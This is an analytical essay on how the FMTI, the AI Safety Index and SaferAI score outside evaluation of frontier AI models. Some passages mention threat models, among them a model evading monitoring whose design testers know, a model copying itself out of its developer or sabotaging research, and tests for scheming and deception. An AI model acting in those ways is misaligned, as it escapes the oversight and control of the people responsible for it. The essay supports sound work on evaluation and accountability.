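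Cohere and AI21 Labs may have earned their points for outside evaluation with much less than a specialist's investigation of one model. Both had used HELM, a public set of tests that also comes from Stanford's centre, and Bommasani and colleagues gave them credit for it under a different indicator, on reproducible tests of trustworthiness. If HELM scores also counted as outside evaluation, which seems likely, results from a standard set of tests earned as much credit as a specialist's investigation. The rule allows this because it sets no minimum depth, so a point for outside evaluation shows only that some outside result exists and that the developer has mentioned it.

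Stanford CRFM gave GPT-4 no point for mitigations because outsiders had no access to "GPT-4 early", a version from before the safety training, and so couldn't measure how much difference that training had made. This requirement is sensible, but it isn't in the published conditions, which require only that an outside evaluation be possible. Bommasani and colleagues found that no developer offered a third-party assessment of its safeguards. That may well be true, but the indicator they scored was about whether such an assessment could take place.

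*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (May 2024) kept the same indicators and thresholds and applied them to 14 developers. Its scores for whole subjects, read alongside the 2023 results, imply that at least four developers earned the capabilities point: Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and BigCode, a project of Hugging Face and ServiceNow. They also imply that at least Anthropic, OpenAI and BigCode earned the risks point. The only four indicators that no developer earned that year concern a model's impact on society, so at least one developer must have earned each of the other two points, including the mitigations point, which none of the ten developers earned in 2023.

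Anthropic and Meta had both missed the capabilities point the year before, so some developers improved. The figures don't show whether outside results became more common across the industry, since they are minimums and the group of companies had changed. Later results can't extend the comparison because Bommasani and colleagues revised the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter.

### When only the evaluator publishes

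A result that appears only on the evaluator's website does not count as disclosed under the 2023 and 2024 rule, so Rowan's score of zero is correct. Whether that score is fair depends on what it is meant to describe.

The rule makes sense if the score describes the developer. Rowan did nothing to tell its customers about Corvid's findings, and may even have hoped that nobody would notice them. Giving Rowan a point would reward it for Corvid's openness. Companies with the most popular models would collect such points without effort, because outsiders most want to test those models. Many customers will also read only the system card, so it matters whether the card directs them to unfavorable findings.

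Limiting the search to the developer's website is also practical, because scorers know when they have finished looking. Even with that limit, the two scorers in 2023 initially agreed on only 85.2% of their judgements. If material on any evaluator's website could count, scorers would have to decide which blogs and preprints amounted to an evaluation, and whether each had tested the right version of the model. A link from the developer takes almost no effort to add, and it resolves some of these questions by confirming that the developer accepts the report as being about its model.

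However, the indicator is worded as a question about the model: "Are the model's risks evaluated by third parties?" For Rowan's model the true answer is yes, but the score is 0. Anyone who reads the scores without the notes will conclude that no outsider has published an evaluation of the model. Meta and Hugging Face may have lost points this way in 2023. Neither company earned the capabilities or risks point, even though people could download and test their flagship models without permission, and outsiders had very likely published results on at least one of them.

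The rule also gives the developer some control over which results count. Cedar can earn the point by linking to a flattering report, even if it leaves out a damning one. The results most likely to go uncounted come from evaluators who never asked for the developer's cooperation, and who are in some respects the most independent. Bommasani and colleagues say they rely on public information partly in the interest of public accountability. That is a good reason to ignore private documents, but a weaker one to ignore a public report because someone other than the developer published it.

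EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models, made a broader complaint soon after the index appeared. It argued that the FMTI is presented as a measure of model transparency but really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. This accurately describes the third-party rule, since Cedar has better documentation than Rowan even though the public knows the same amount about both models. It is less damaging as a criticism, because good documentation of outside findings is worth having and only developers can put it in a system card.

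The developer's reference should still count towards the score, but as a separate point. One indicator could record whether anyone can read an independent evaluation of the model, wherever it appears, and another could record whether the developer tells its readers about it. Rowan would then get one point and Cedar two. A developer that buried a critical report would score on the first indicator but not the second, whereas now it gets a single zero. The extra searching would be a lot of work for a small academic team, though inviting evaluators to submit their own reports could reduce it.

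## What does the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index reward?

The 2025 FMTI rewards developers for disclosing who evaluated their models and on what terms. Unlike the 2023 and 2024 editions, it gives no point for publishing what an outside evaluator found, so a developer can earn full marks for third-party evaluation without releasing any results.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The 2026 paper by Wan and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the 2025 study.

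### The two indicators

Two of the 100 indicators now cover third-party evaluation. Wan and colleagues' paper includes a one-line question for each. The full notes, with sample answers, are in the reports on individual companies, such as Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

*Pre-deployment risk evaluation* covers evaluations of the model by outsiders before its release. To earn the point, the developer must name the evaluators, disclose any payment between the parties, and disclose the terms of the analysis, such as the conditions for releasing the results and the developer's control over them. In the sample answer, a developer gives METR early access, and neither pays the other. METR decides whether to release its results and what to include, but must let the developer review them first.

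*External risk evaluation* covers everyone the developer has contracted to evaluate risks, before or after release. The developer must give statistics about them, such as the number of companies, non-profits, government bodies and individual researchers. The sample answer reports two non-profits, five independent contractors, no government entities and 20 researchers, without naming any of them.

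| | Pre-deployment risk evaluation | External risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Bodies "significantly or fully independent of the developer" | Any contracted party |
| When they did the work | Before release | At any time |
| What the developer must disclose | Names, terms and payments | Numbers of each type of party |
| Point for disclosing that there were none | Yes | Yes |
| Findings required | No | No |

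Disclosing names, terms and payments is enough for the pre-deployment point, and disclosing a set of numbers is enough for the external risk point. A developer could therefore earn the first at level 2 of the previous section's disclosure scale, where the public knows the evaluator's name, and the second at level 1. At both levels, the developer has only acknowledged the evaluation.

Some of the changes are clear improvements. A developer that reports having had no outside evaluation now earns the point, which it probably didn't in 2023. A developer with a non-disclosure agreement can still earn the pre-deployment point if it names every evaluator and discloses the terms that the agreement doesn't cover. The FMTI team also asks about payment and control, which gives readers some means of judging evaluators' independence.

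The external risk indicator does not test whether the contracted parties are independent. Its notes state that they need not be external entities, so Meta could count Scale AI despite owning 49% of it.

These two indicators on outside evaluators replace the four earlier ones on third-party evaluation of capabilities, limitations, risks and mitigations. Wan and colleagues merged limitations and risks into one group and added these two indicators to it. The groups on capabilities and mitigations no longer have an indicator on third-party evaluation.

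The new rules can reverse a developer's score. Suppose Corvid, the imaginary laboratory, tests models from Cedar and another developer, Elm, before release. Cedar links to Corvid's full report but discloses nothing about their agreement. Elm keeps the results private, but it names Corvid and states that it paid a fee and has the right to withhold the results. A third developer, Hazel, states that nobody outside the company tested its model.

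| Developer | Corvid's findings | 2023 risks point | 2025 pre-deployment point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Public in full | 1 | 0 |
| Elm | Private | 0 | 1 |
| Hazel | None exist | Probably 0 | 1 |

### From draft to final score

The FMTI team scores each company from a report that covers all 100 indicators. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. The team compiled the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI from public documents.

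For those six companies, Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search the same kinds of source. The agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on an average of 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check its findings.

Two members of the team then scored each report separately, as in earlier years. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements, up from 85.3% in 2024.

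The agreement rate is good, though some agreement would occur by chance. The average score before the companies replied was about 31 out of 100, and two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. High agreement also doesn't show that an indicator measures the right thing, since two people can easily agree that a developer has not disclosed a payment.

All 13 companies could respond to their draft scores, including the six that had not submitted reports. They had one week to give an initial response, and many then exchanged long emails or met online with the team. Changes to disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators per company raised scores by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. A few scores changed because the team had standardised how it applied a rule across companies.

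Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* records how Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revised its answer on the indicator about which risks a developer considers. Writer first gave a loose list and offered a fuller technical report to customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. It then updated its answer to list four specific groups of risks, and earned the point.

The final scores therefore depend partly on how much work a company puts into the process, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. This is especially relevant to the pre-deployment indicator, where a developer that has already named its evaluators may need to add only two sentences, one on terms and one on payment.

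Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, began a role at Google in October 2025, which created a potential conflict of interest. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all scores by then, that Klyman took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### Who earned the points

Five of the 13 companies earned the external risk point, and only two, IBM and Writer, earned the pre-deployment point. The table shows all five indicators in the risks group.

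| Company | Lists the risks it considered | Publishes its own risk tests | Lets others rerun those tests | Pre-deployment risk evaluation | External risk evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
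| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |
| Companies with the point | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | |

Wan and colleagues don't state the pre-deployment count, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The companies' percentages for the risks group add up to 21 points, 19 of which come from the other four indicators. The published reports on IBM and Writer confirm that those two companies earned the remaining two points.

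The average for the group was 32%, with IBM at 100% and four companies at zero. Companies were much more willing to report what their models can do, and 12 of the 13 published capability evaluations. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help to sell a model, while published risks could increase the developer's legal liability.

At least two companies that scored zero had given several well-known evaluators early access, so the table doesn't show that outsiders tested only two of the 13 models before release. Wan and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that only some companies enable third parties to assess their models before deployment, which may be true but isn't what the indicator measures.

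### Four companies' answers

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and the American and British government institutes as evaluators of o3 before its release. It also records which risks they examined and that outside assessors had access to early versions and the final release candidate. OpenAI scored zero because it had not disclosed the terms of the evaluators' work or any payments.

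OpenAI did publish outside evaluators' findings. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said that it reports them in its system cards where possible and relevant, and gave o3's card as an example. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes outside laboratories as using their own methods. Neither disclosure covers what the pre-deployment indicator requires. By 2026 OpenAI was willing to tell the Future of Life Institute about its publication terms and its offers of payment, so a similar answer in 2025 would probably have earned the point.

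Anthropic also scored zero, on the grounds that it had not disclosed its terms of engagement. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* names Apollo Research, Deloitte, the two government institutes, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its possible welfare. It also reports that Deloitte's red-teamers rated Claude Sonnet 4 about level with Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. According to the report, the nuclear agency gives Anthropic only high-level results, to protect sensitive information, and this restriction is arguably a term of that evaluation.

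Anthropic's report marks several passages as probably not counting. These passages describe outsiders, such as Faculty and SecureBio, who helped build tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation.

IBM earned the point with an unusually candid answer. Stanford CRFM records that IBM paid two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of its Granite models before release, and that both gave their results directly to IBM. IBM also gave early access to Salesforce and LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which run public rankings of models. They send IBM their results privately, and IBM can choose not to have them published.

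That last detail is useful to anyone who sees a Granite model on a leaderboard, because it means IBM could have kept a poor result off it. But IBM gives no findings in its answer and refers only to "select Granite models", without specifying whether they include Granite 3.3, the flagship model that the FMTI team scored. In its answer on contracted parties, IBM says HiddenLayer manually tested Granite-vision, whereas Wan and colleagues list Granite 3.3 as accepting only text.

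The point awarded to Writer is the hardest to defend. Writer's answer matches the sample answer almost word for word, but names the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) instead of METR. BFCL ranks models by how well they use other software, which is a capability, not a risk. The sample answer refers to a capabilities evaluation, so the scorers were following their own example. But under the external risk indicator, they noted that it was unclear what risk evaluations BFCL carries out. A reader who sees a point for "Pre-deployment risk evaluation" will naturally assume that somebody tested the model for risks.

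Writer's answer may be true even though it copies the sample, since short answers to a standard question often look alike. But a company can earn this point by filling in a template, and the published justification doesn't mention any check with the leaderboard. Writer therefore scores above OpenAI and Anthropic on this indicator, although both had specialists look for dangerous behavior.

The scorers also departed from the published rule on contracted parties. The company Writer disclosed that it had contracted one outside party to assess bias and other risks. Stanford CRFM gave it no point, partly because Writer hadn't named the party, although the notes call for numbers and the sample answer includes no names. A better reason for the zero would have been that Writer didn't say whether the party was a company or a non-profit.

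OpenAI earned the same point for what Stanford CRFM describes as "two contracted parties". These are apparently the two government institutes that OpenAI had given early access. The answer doesn't show that either institute had a contract, or that the list is complete. The scorers seem to have valued names over numbers, which is reasonable because readers can look up a name, but the notes should then require names.

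### Indicators that make outside testing easier

Several other indicators concern conditions for outside testing. The safe harbour indicator measures whether the developer discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith.

Another indicator is whether the developer discloses how outside researchers can get free credits for using its model. Five companies earned this point, and Wan and colleagues write that all five provide credits. But Stanford CRFM gave one of them, Writer, the point for disclosing that it has no researcher access programme. A developer can therefore earn the point by disclosing its policy, even if it offers no free credits.

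The indicator on rerunning a developer's risk tests is more demanding, because the developer must release code and prompts that let an outsider reproduce all the risk evaluations it reports. Only IBM earned this point. It reported results from AttaQ, a test with public prompts, on seven kinds of risk, including violence, deception and leaks of personal information. Anthropic reported a far wider range of tests, on subjects from biological weapons to blackmail, but did not earn the point because some of those tests are private. The rule makes it easier to pass by reporting only a few public tests than by also reporting sensitive ones.

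### Is it enough to name the evaluator?

One objection to the 2025 rules is that naming an evaluator does not show what the evaluator found. METR would appear on OpenAI's list whether it had found o3 harmless or dangerous. The list also leaves out evaluators' doubts about their own work. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR warned in its comments that testing capabilities before release is not sufficient by itself to manage risk.

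Wan and colleagues don't give a specific reason for dropping the requirement to publish results. They redesigned the index as a whole because earlier editions had rewarded some disclosures of little use, and because they wanted to focus more on how companies behave as organisations. On outside evaluators, they point to a lack of standardisation and uncertainty about the evaluators' independence.

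These are good reasons to ask about terms and payments. Suppose Elm hires four laboratories before a release, and two of them find serious problems. Elm's contracts let it choose which reports to publish, so it publishes only the two favorable ones. Under the 2023 rule, Elm earns the point, and its customers are likely to believe that every outside test went well. Those customers would have been better off with no reports. If Elm had to disclose its right to choose, readers would at least know to be suspicious.

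But this is an argument for requiring terms as well as findings. Readers need the terms mainly to decide how far to trust the findings. If a developer publishes only the terms, as Elm does in the earlier table, readers learn that it can hide unfavorable findings but not whether there are any.

The new rule may also be easier to apply, since scorers can quickly see whether an answer mentions payment but may argue over whether two vague sentences amount to a finding. The old rule allowed summaries and, for risks, justified omissions, so it already dealt with most findings that are too dangerous to publish in full.

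None of the index's 100 indicators requires a company to disclose an outside evaluator's findings. The indicator on publishing risk evaluations is about the developer's own tests. A company therefore gets the same risks score whether its outside evaluators found nothing wrong or urged it not to release the model.

The team could correct this by keeping the pre-deployment indicator and adding another for whether the public can read at least a summary of an outside evaluator's findings. Based on their 2025 disclosures, IBM would earn the existing point for terms and OpenAI would earn the new point for findings. These scores would describe both companies better than the current ones, which give IBM the only available point and OpenAI none.

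## How does the AI Safety Index grade third-party testing?

The AI Safety Index grades third-party testing only as part of risk assessment, which gets a single letter grade. The Future of Life Institute's panel decides that grade by weighing the evidence on third-party testing along with much other evidence. Readers can look up the evidence and the grade, but not how much the testing evidence affected the grade.

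The latest edition of the index, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it on its home page in early December. The Institute calls the index biannual, so another edition may come soon.

### Two indicators out of six

The AI Safety Index grades third-party testing under Risk Assessment, one of its six domains. Three of the domain's six indicators concern the developer's own work: its tests for dangerous capabilities, its elicitation (efforts to draw out everything the model can do), and its human uplift trials (controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm). The other three concern outsiders, and one of them covers bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of faults.

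The indicator "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations" covers outside checks of the developer's own tests. The Institute's researchers look for the reviewers' names, credentials and conflicts of interest, and for the scope of the review. They also look at whether the reviewers could see the data and logs and rerun or extend the tests, and whether their findings were published unredacted.

"Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" covers whether outsiders can test the model itself before its public release. The Institute judges this by how comprehensive the tests were, how deep the evaluators' access went and how much autonomy they had, which it assesses along its four dimensions of independence. An evaluator's freedom to publish counts towards autonomy, but the definition doesn't require publication. A company could therefore score well on this indicator at level 3 of the disclosure scale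 used earlier, where the public knows who tested the model, on what subject and with what access, but not what they found.

The first indicator's reference to unredacted findings is the closest thing in either this index or the 2025 FMTI to a request for a third party's results. But publication is only one of several things the researchers look for there, and a company can't pass or fail on it.

### From evidence to a letter

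The Future of Life Institute emailed its 35-question survey to the companies on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The same day, its researchers gave the expert panel grading sheets that set out the evidence, with a column for each company. The experts graded only the domains they knew about. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and could add comments.

The Institute then turned the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

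The grading sheet for Risk Assessment includes a short description of each grade. These are the parts that concern outsiders:

| Grade | What the scale expects from outsiders |
|---|---|
| A | Strong independent review |
| B | Limited external review |
| C | Little external input |
| D | No external review |
| F | No credible assessment of any kind |

The Institute doesn't define terms such as "external review." If it means outsiders checking the developer's own tests, no company in the index deserves a B, but several could if it also includes outsiders testing the model. Each grade description also covers how well the developer tests its own model and controls serious harms, so an expert has to decide how to grade a company that fits one grade on its own tests and another on outside scrutiny.

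The Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators and lets the experts decide how much each one counts. Two experts could therefore agree about a developer's performance on every indicator but give it different grades, because one cares most about the developer's own tests and the other about independent review.

| Indicator | Maple's performance | First expert's weight | Second expert's weight |
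|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | A (4) | 50% | 10% |
| Elicitation | A (4) | 10% | 10% |
| Human uplift trials | F (0) | 10% | 10% |
| Independent review | F (0) | 10% | 50% |
| Outside testing before release | B (3) | 10% | 10% |
| Bug bounties | B (3) | 10% | 10% |
| Result | | 3.0, a B | 1.4, a D+ |

On the Institute's scale, a B is worth 3.0 and a D+ 1.3, so Maple's average is 2.15, a C. If Maple then commissions an excellent independent review and publishes all of it, both experts' results rise to 3.4, a B+. That is one step up from the first expert's B and two whole letters up from the second expert's D+. Real panellists don't have to calculate anything, so their weights are even harder to work out.

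Independent review has even less effect on the overall grade. If every expert weighted the six indicators equally, each would make up a thirty-sixth of a company's overall score, so going from an F to an A on independent review would add about 0.11 points. By comparison, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points in July 2026.

### What the researchers found

The Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" on independent review for all nine companies, as it had for all eight in December 2025, so this indicator hasn't distinguished between companies in either edition. The label also doesn't show whether a review never happened or happened in private. The survey includes questions on outside testing, but none covers a review of the developer's own tests, so it didn't prompt companies to mention a review they had commissioned privately.

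There was much more to record on outside testing. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 names only the UK's AI Security Institute, but three others are fuller:

| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Muse Spark (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and external red-teamers | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design |
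| Subjects | Biology, hacking, deception and sabotage | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, deception, loss of control, hacking and biology |
| Deepest access | A version with no safety training or filters | The model with relevant filters off | A version with no safety training or filters |
| Longest access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
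| Payment | Offered to all, though some decline | Yes | Not stated |
| Who may publish | Evaluators, but with OpenAI's approval for results from before release | Google DeepMind, in its own summary | Not stated |
| Finished before wide use inside the company | No | Not stated | Yes |

OpenAI gave its evaluators the most access. They had early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates, and could read the model's written reasoning if they needed to. The AI Security Institute also saw prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, including the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content. OpenAI told the Institute that this made it easier to find weaknesses, which is plausible, since testers who know how a monitoring system works have a better idea of how to avoid it.

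Google DeepMind gave evaluators shallower access. It turned off the filters that block dangerous answers, but it didn't report giving anyone a version without safety training. A model trained to refuse may decline a task it could have done, so evaluators can underestimate its abilities. The company also didn't say which of its three evaluators tested which of the four subjects. The researchers took some details of the testing from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, because the card for 3.1 Pro referred readers to it.

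Meta's list is the longest but also the hardest to interpret, because it includes Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, and four organisations that helped design tests. Meta does summarise Apollo Research's findings in its own report.

"Pre-deployment" here means before public release, so outside tests can end too late to prevent harm from internal use. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely when the outside tests finished. In its survey answers, OpenAI acknowledged that internal use becomes riskier as models get better at hacking, since a model that could also work alone for long periods might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research.

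The survey also lists six possible arrangements for publishing outsiders' findings, and companies can tick as many as apply. OpenAI ticked all but one, a prior commitment to reproduce an independently written report in the system card without redactions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't tick that one either, and Meta skipped the question. No company therefore reported the only listed arrangement that would guarantee readers of the system card an evaluator's own account in full.

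Z.ai ticked the option that it had commissioned no outside tests of its model, GLM-5, and was the only company to state this plainly. The researchers found no mention of outside testing in xAI's system card, or in public material from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. A statement like Z.ai's would earn a point under the 2025 FMTI, but it doesn't seem to have helped the company's grade here. That seems right for an index of safety practices, because disclosing a lack of outside testing doesn't make a model safer.

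The outside testing entries also contain almost nothing about what the evaluators found. Apollo Research concluded that GPT-5.5 showed no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models, but the sheet includes this under the developer's own tests. It lists Irregular's hacking tests without the results, which an expert would have had to look up in OpenAI's system card.

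### The Risk Assessment grades

These are the grades from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and July 2026 editions. The December grades include the published numerical scores, but the July edition has only letters for each domain.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ |
| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ |
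| xAI | D (1.18) | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F |

According to the Institute, OpenAI now leads this domain because it tests for more kinds of risk and works with a variety of outside parties. Its letter grade doesn't reflect that lead, since two other companies also received a C+.

The panel's comments are more informative than its grades. Two experts thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic for testing whether its models scheme and whether they can do AI research on their own. The panel was harsher about outside scrutiny, finding that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" and that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". The Institute adds that evaluators are less independent when the developer pays them, and cites Google DeepMind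 and OpenAI as examples. It says other companies disclosed too little about evaluators' ties and freedom to publish.

The panel is right to worry about payment, but the two companies it named are the two that answered the question about it. Anthropic and Meta left that question blank, and Meta at least very likely paid a consultancy like Deloitte. The panel also criticised silence, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a general complaint about missing information does less damage than a specific one about money. The Institute could remove this incentive to stay silent by telling its experts to assume that a developer paid its evaluators unless it says otherwise.

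### Changes between editions

The wording of the two indicators barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute had carried them over from the July 2025 edition, keeping 32 of its 34 indicators and dropping two that relied on one-off tests of models' robustness.

The Institute did change the material that accompanies the definitions. In December 2025, it gave its experts extracts from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as background. In July 2026, it added state laws from California, New York and Illinois, and placed the Illinois audit requirement beside the indicator on independent review. It tells the experts that these are context, not grading rules. It also added one question to the survey, bringing the total to 35. The new question appears to be the one about each evaluator's ties to the company.

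Companies' disclosures changed much more. Google DeepMind didn't name the outsiders who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the longest access it gave any tester fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks. Meta went from not mentioning outside testing to listing eight organisations, and its grade rose from D to D+. xAI had reported that unnamed outsiders tested Grok 4, one of them for more than five weeks, but it didn't return the survey in 2026.

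The clearest case is Z.ai, which reported in 2025 that a research academy under China's industry ministry had tested its model, and that evaluators could publish without its approval after the model's release. The panel singled it out as the only company to allow this. Z.ai commissioned no outside evaluators for GLM-5, and its grade fell from D+ to F. Losing its only outside evaluator is a good reason for a lower grade, but the Institute doesn't explain why it lowered Z.ai's.

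Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F. The researchers recorded no independent review, outside testing or bug bounty for either company in either edition, so outside scrutiny can't explain the drop. More likely, the panel became stricter. It shrank from eight experts to seven over the period, and Robert Trager of Oxford University joined it. An F is arguably the correct grade for companies that disclose so little, so the earlier D may have been the mistake. But anyone comparing the two editions would think both companies had got worse.

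The Institute says that keeping the indicators stable lets readers track each company over time, but that only works if the experts' standards are stable too. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from B to C+, and the published material doesn't show how much of the drop came from changes in their conduct and how much from a tougher panel.

### What expert judgement gains and costs

Expert judgement has advantages for grading third-party testing. An AI safety expert would probably not treat the leaderboard that earned Writer its FMTI point as equal to government specialists attacking a model with its safeguards removed. Experts can also give less weight to an evaluator that the developer partly owns, or notice when a long list of names comes with little detail. It is also harder for developers to satisfy experts by filling in a template.

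Panellists can also object to the criteria. One complained to the Future of Life Institute that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test. A company could have excellent outside testing on hacking and biology and still miss a harm that is already happening, and a points-based checklist would not reveal the gap.

Outsiders can't reproduce the AI Safety Index's grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes neither its experts' individual grades nor any measure of how far they disagreed, whereas the FMTI team publishes a score and a reason for every indicator, along with how often its two scorers agreed. In December 2025, the Institute required at least three grades before it would calculate an average for a domain. Its July 2026 report doesn't mention this rule, though the Institute may still follow it.

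A few experts can change a company's score substantially. At least four people graded Risk Assessment in December, because one company scored 3.18 and no three grades on the Institute's scale have that average. If exactly four people graded it, one of them changing a grade by a full letter would move a company's score by 0.25, almost the difference between a B and a B-. Google DeepMind was 0.02 points short of a B- in December.

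Small score changes can also attract attention that they don't deserve. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and the tables in its full report list the C, but the text of the full report has a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

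The Institute could disclose more about how its grades are reached and still keep most of the benefits of expert judgement. Confidentiality probably helps the experts to be frank, but the Institute could publish the range of grades without naming the experts. It could also ask them to grade each indicator before grading the domain. For Risk Assessment alone, that would add 54 grades per expert, which is a lot to ask of busy academics. Grading just the two indicators on third-party evaluation would add 18, and would show readers what the panel thought of each company's third-party testing.

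### Relying on the companies' answers

The survey provides much of the detail about outside testing, including how long evaluators had access and whether the developer paid them. Companies have an incentive to reply, since returning the survey is an indicator in another domain. But the Future of Life Institute has to trust that their answers are accurate.

Outsiders can check some answers. OpenAI, for example, said that METR had published its own report after OpenAI's review, and quoted METR's statement that the review had not changed its conclusions. Anyone can compare that answer with METR's report. To check a claim that payment never depends on the findings, outsiders would need to see contracts that aren't public.

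Some of the problems can be found just by reading the survey answers more closely. One survey question is whether the company released the same version of its model that went through the final round of safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had made further changes and described all of them in its documentation, but added a note that there had been very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the model card did not mention. The researchers copied the chosen option into the grading sheet but left out the note. An expert who read only the sheet would have believed that Google DeepMind had documented everything. The same answer and note also appear under OpenAI's name in the published survey, evidently by mistake.

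Meta reported that its outside tests finished before wide internal use began, which is the safer order. The researchers entered this answer in the grading sheet, but the Institute states in its written findings that OpenAI is the only company to disclose whether outside tests finished before or after wide internal use.

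## How do other scoring frameworks treat third-party evaluations?

SaferAI scores what companies promise in their safety policies, while the AI Agent Index records who has tested a product. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluations, separates third-party results from developers' own. STREAM, a reporting standard, grades how fully a developer describes a test, regardless of who ran it.

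### SaferAI's scores for promises

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, with five steps in between. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

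Ten of the 65 criteria concern third parties. The table gives the best score on each and each criterion's share of the total score, calculated from the published weights.

| What the framework should promise | Share of total score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will look for unknown risks before release | 1.5% | 10% (Amazon) |
| Outsiders will review the company's models of how harm could happen | 2% | 50% (Anthropic, G42 and xAI) |
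| Outsiders will review its methods for measuring risk | 0.75% | 25% (G42 and Magic) |
| Outsiders will repeat those measurements or carry them out | 0.75% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Outsiders will review its methods for checking safeguards | 1.5% | 50% (OpenAI) |
| Outsiders will repeat those checks or carry them out | 1.5% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Outside evaluators may write their reports independently | 0.2% | 0% (all 12) |
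| External experts or auditors will review risks, controls and compliance | 2.5% | 90% (G42) |
| Outsiders will verify that security measures are sufficient | Varies | 25% (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Outsiders will verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | Varies | 25% (OpenAI and G42) |

The eight criteria with a fixed share make up about 11% of the total. The other two score a company's promises of outside verification, and those scores replace the ones for describing its own security measures or safeguards if they are higher. No company scored higher this way, so the two criteria didn't affect any company's total.

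The promise to let evaluators write their reports independently counts for the smallest share of the score, although it is probably the most useful to the public. A company that earned full marks for it would gain less than a fifth of a percentage point. All 12 companies scored zero on it, which is consistent with the AI Safety Index's 2026 survey, in which no company reported committing in advance to reproduce an outside report in full.

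G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, at 90%, on the external auditors criterion because it committed to annual audits of its compliance with its framework. The score doesn't show that an audit has taken place. Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10% on this criterion, though both have since reported that several outside organisations tested their flagship models before release. Those tests wouldn't have raised their scores, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks.

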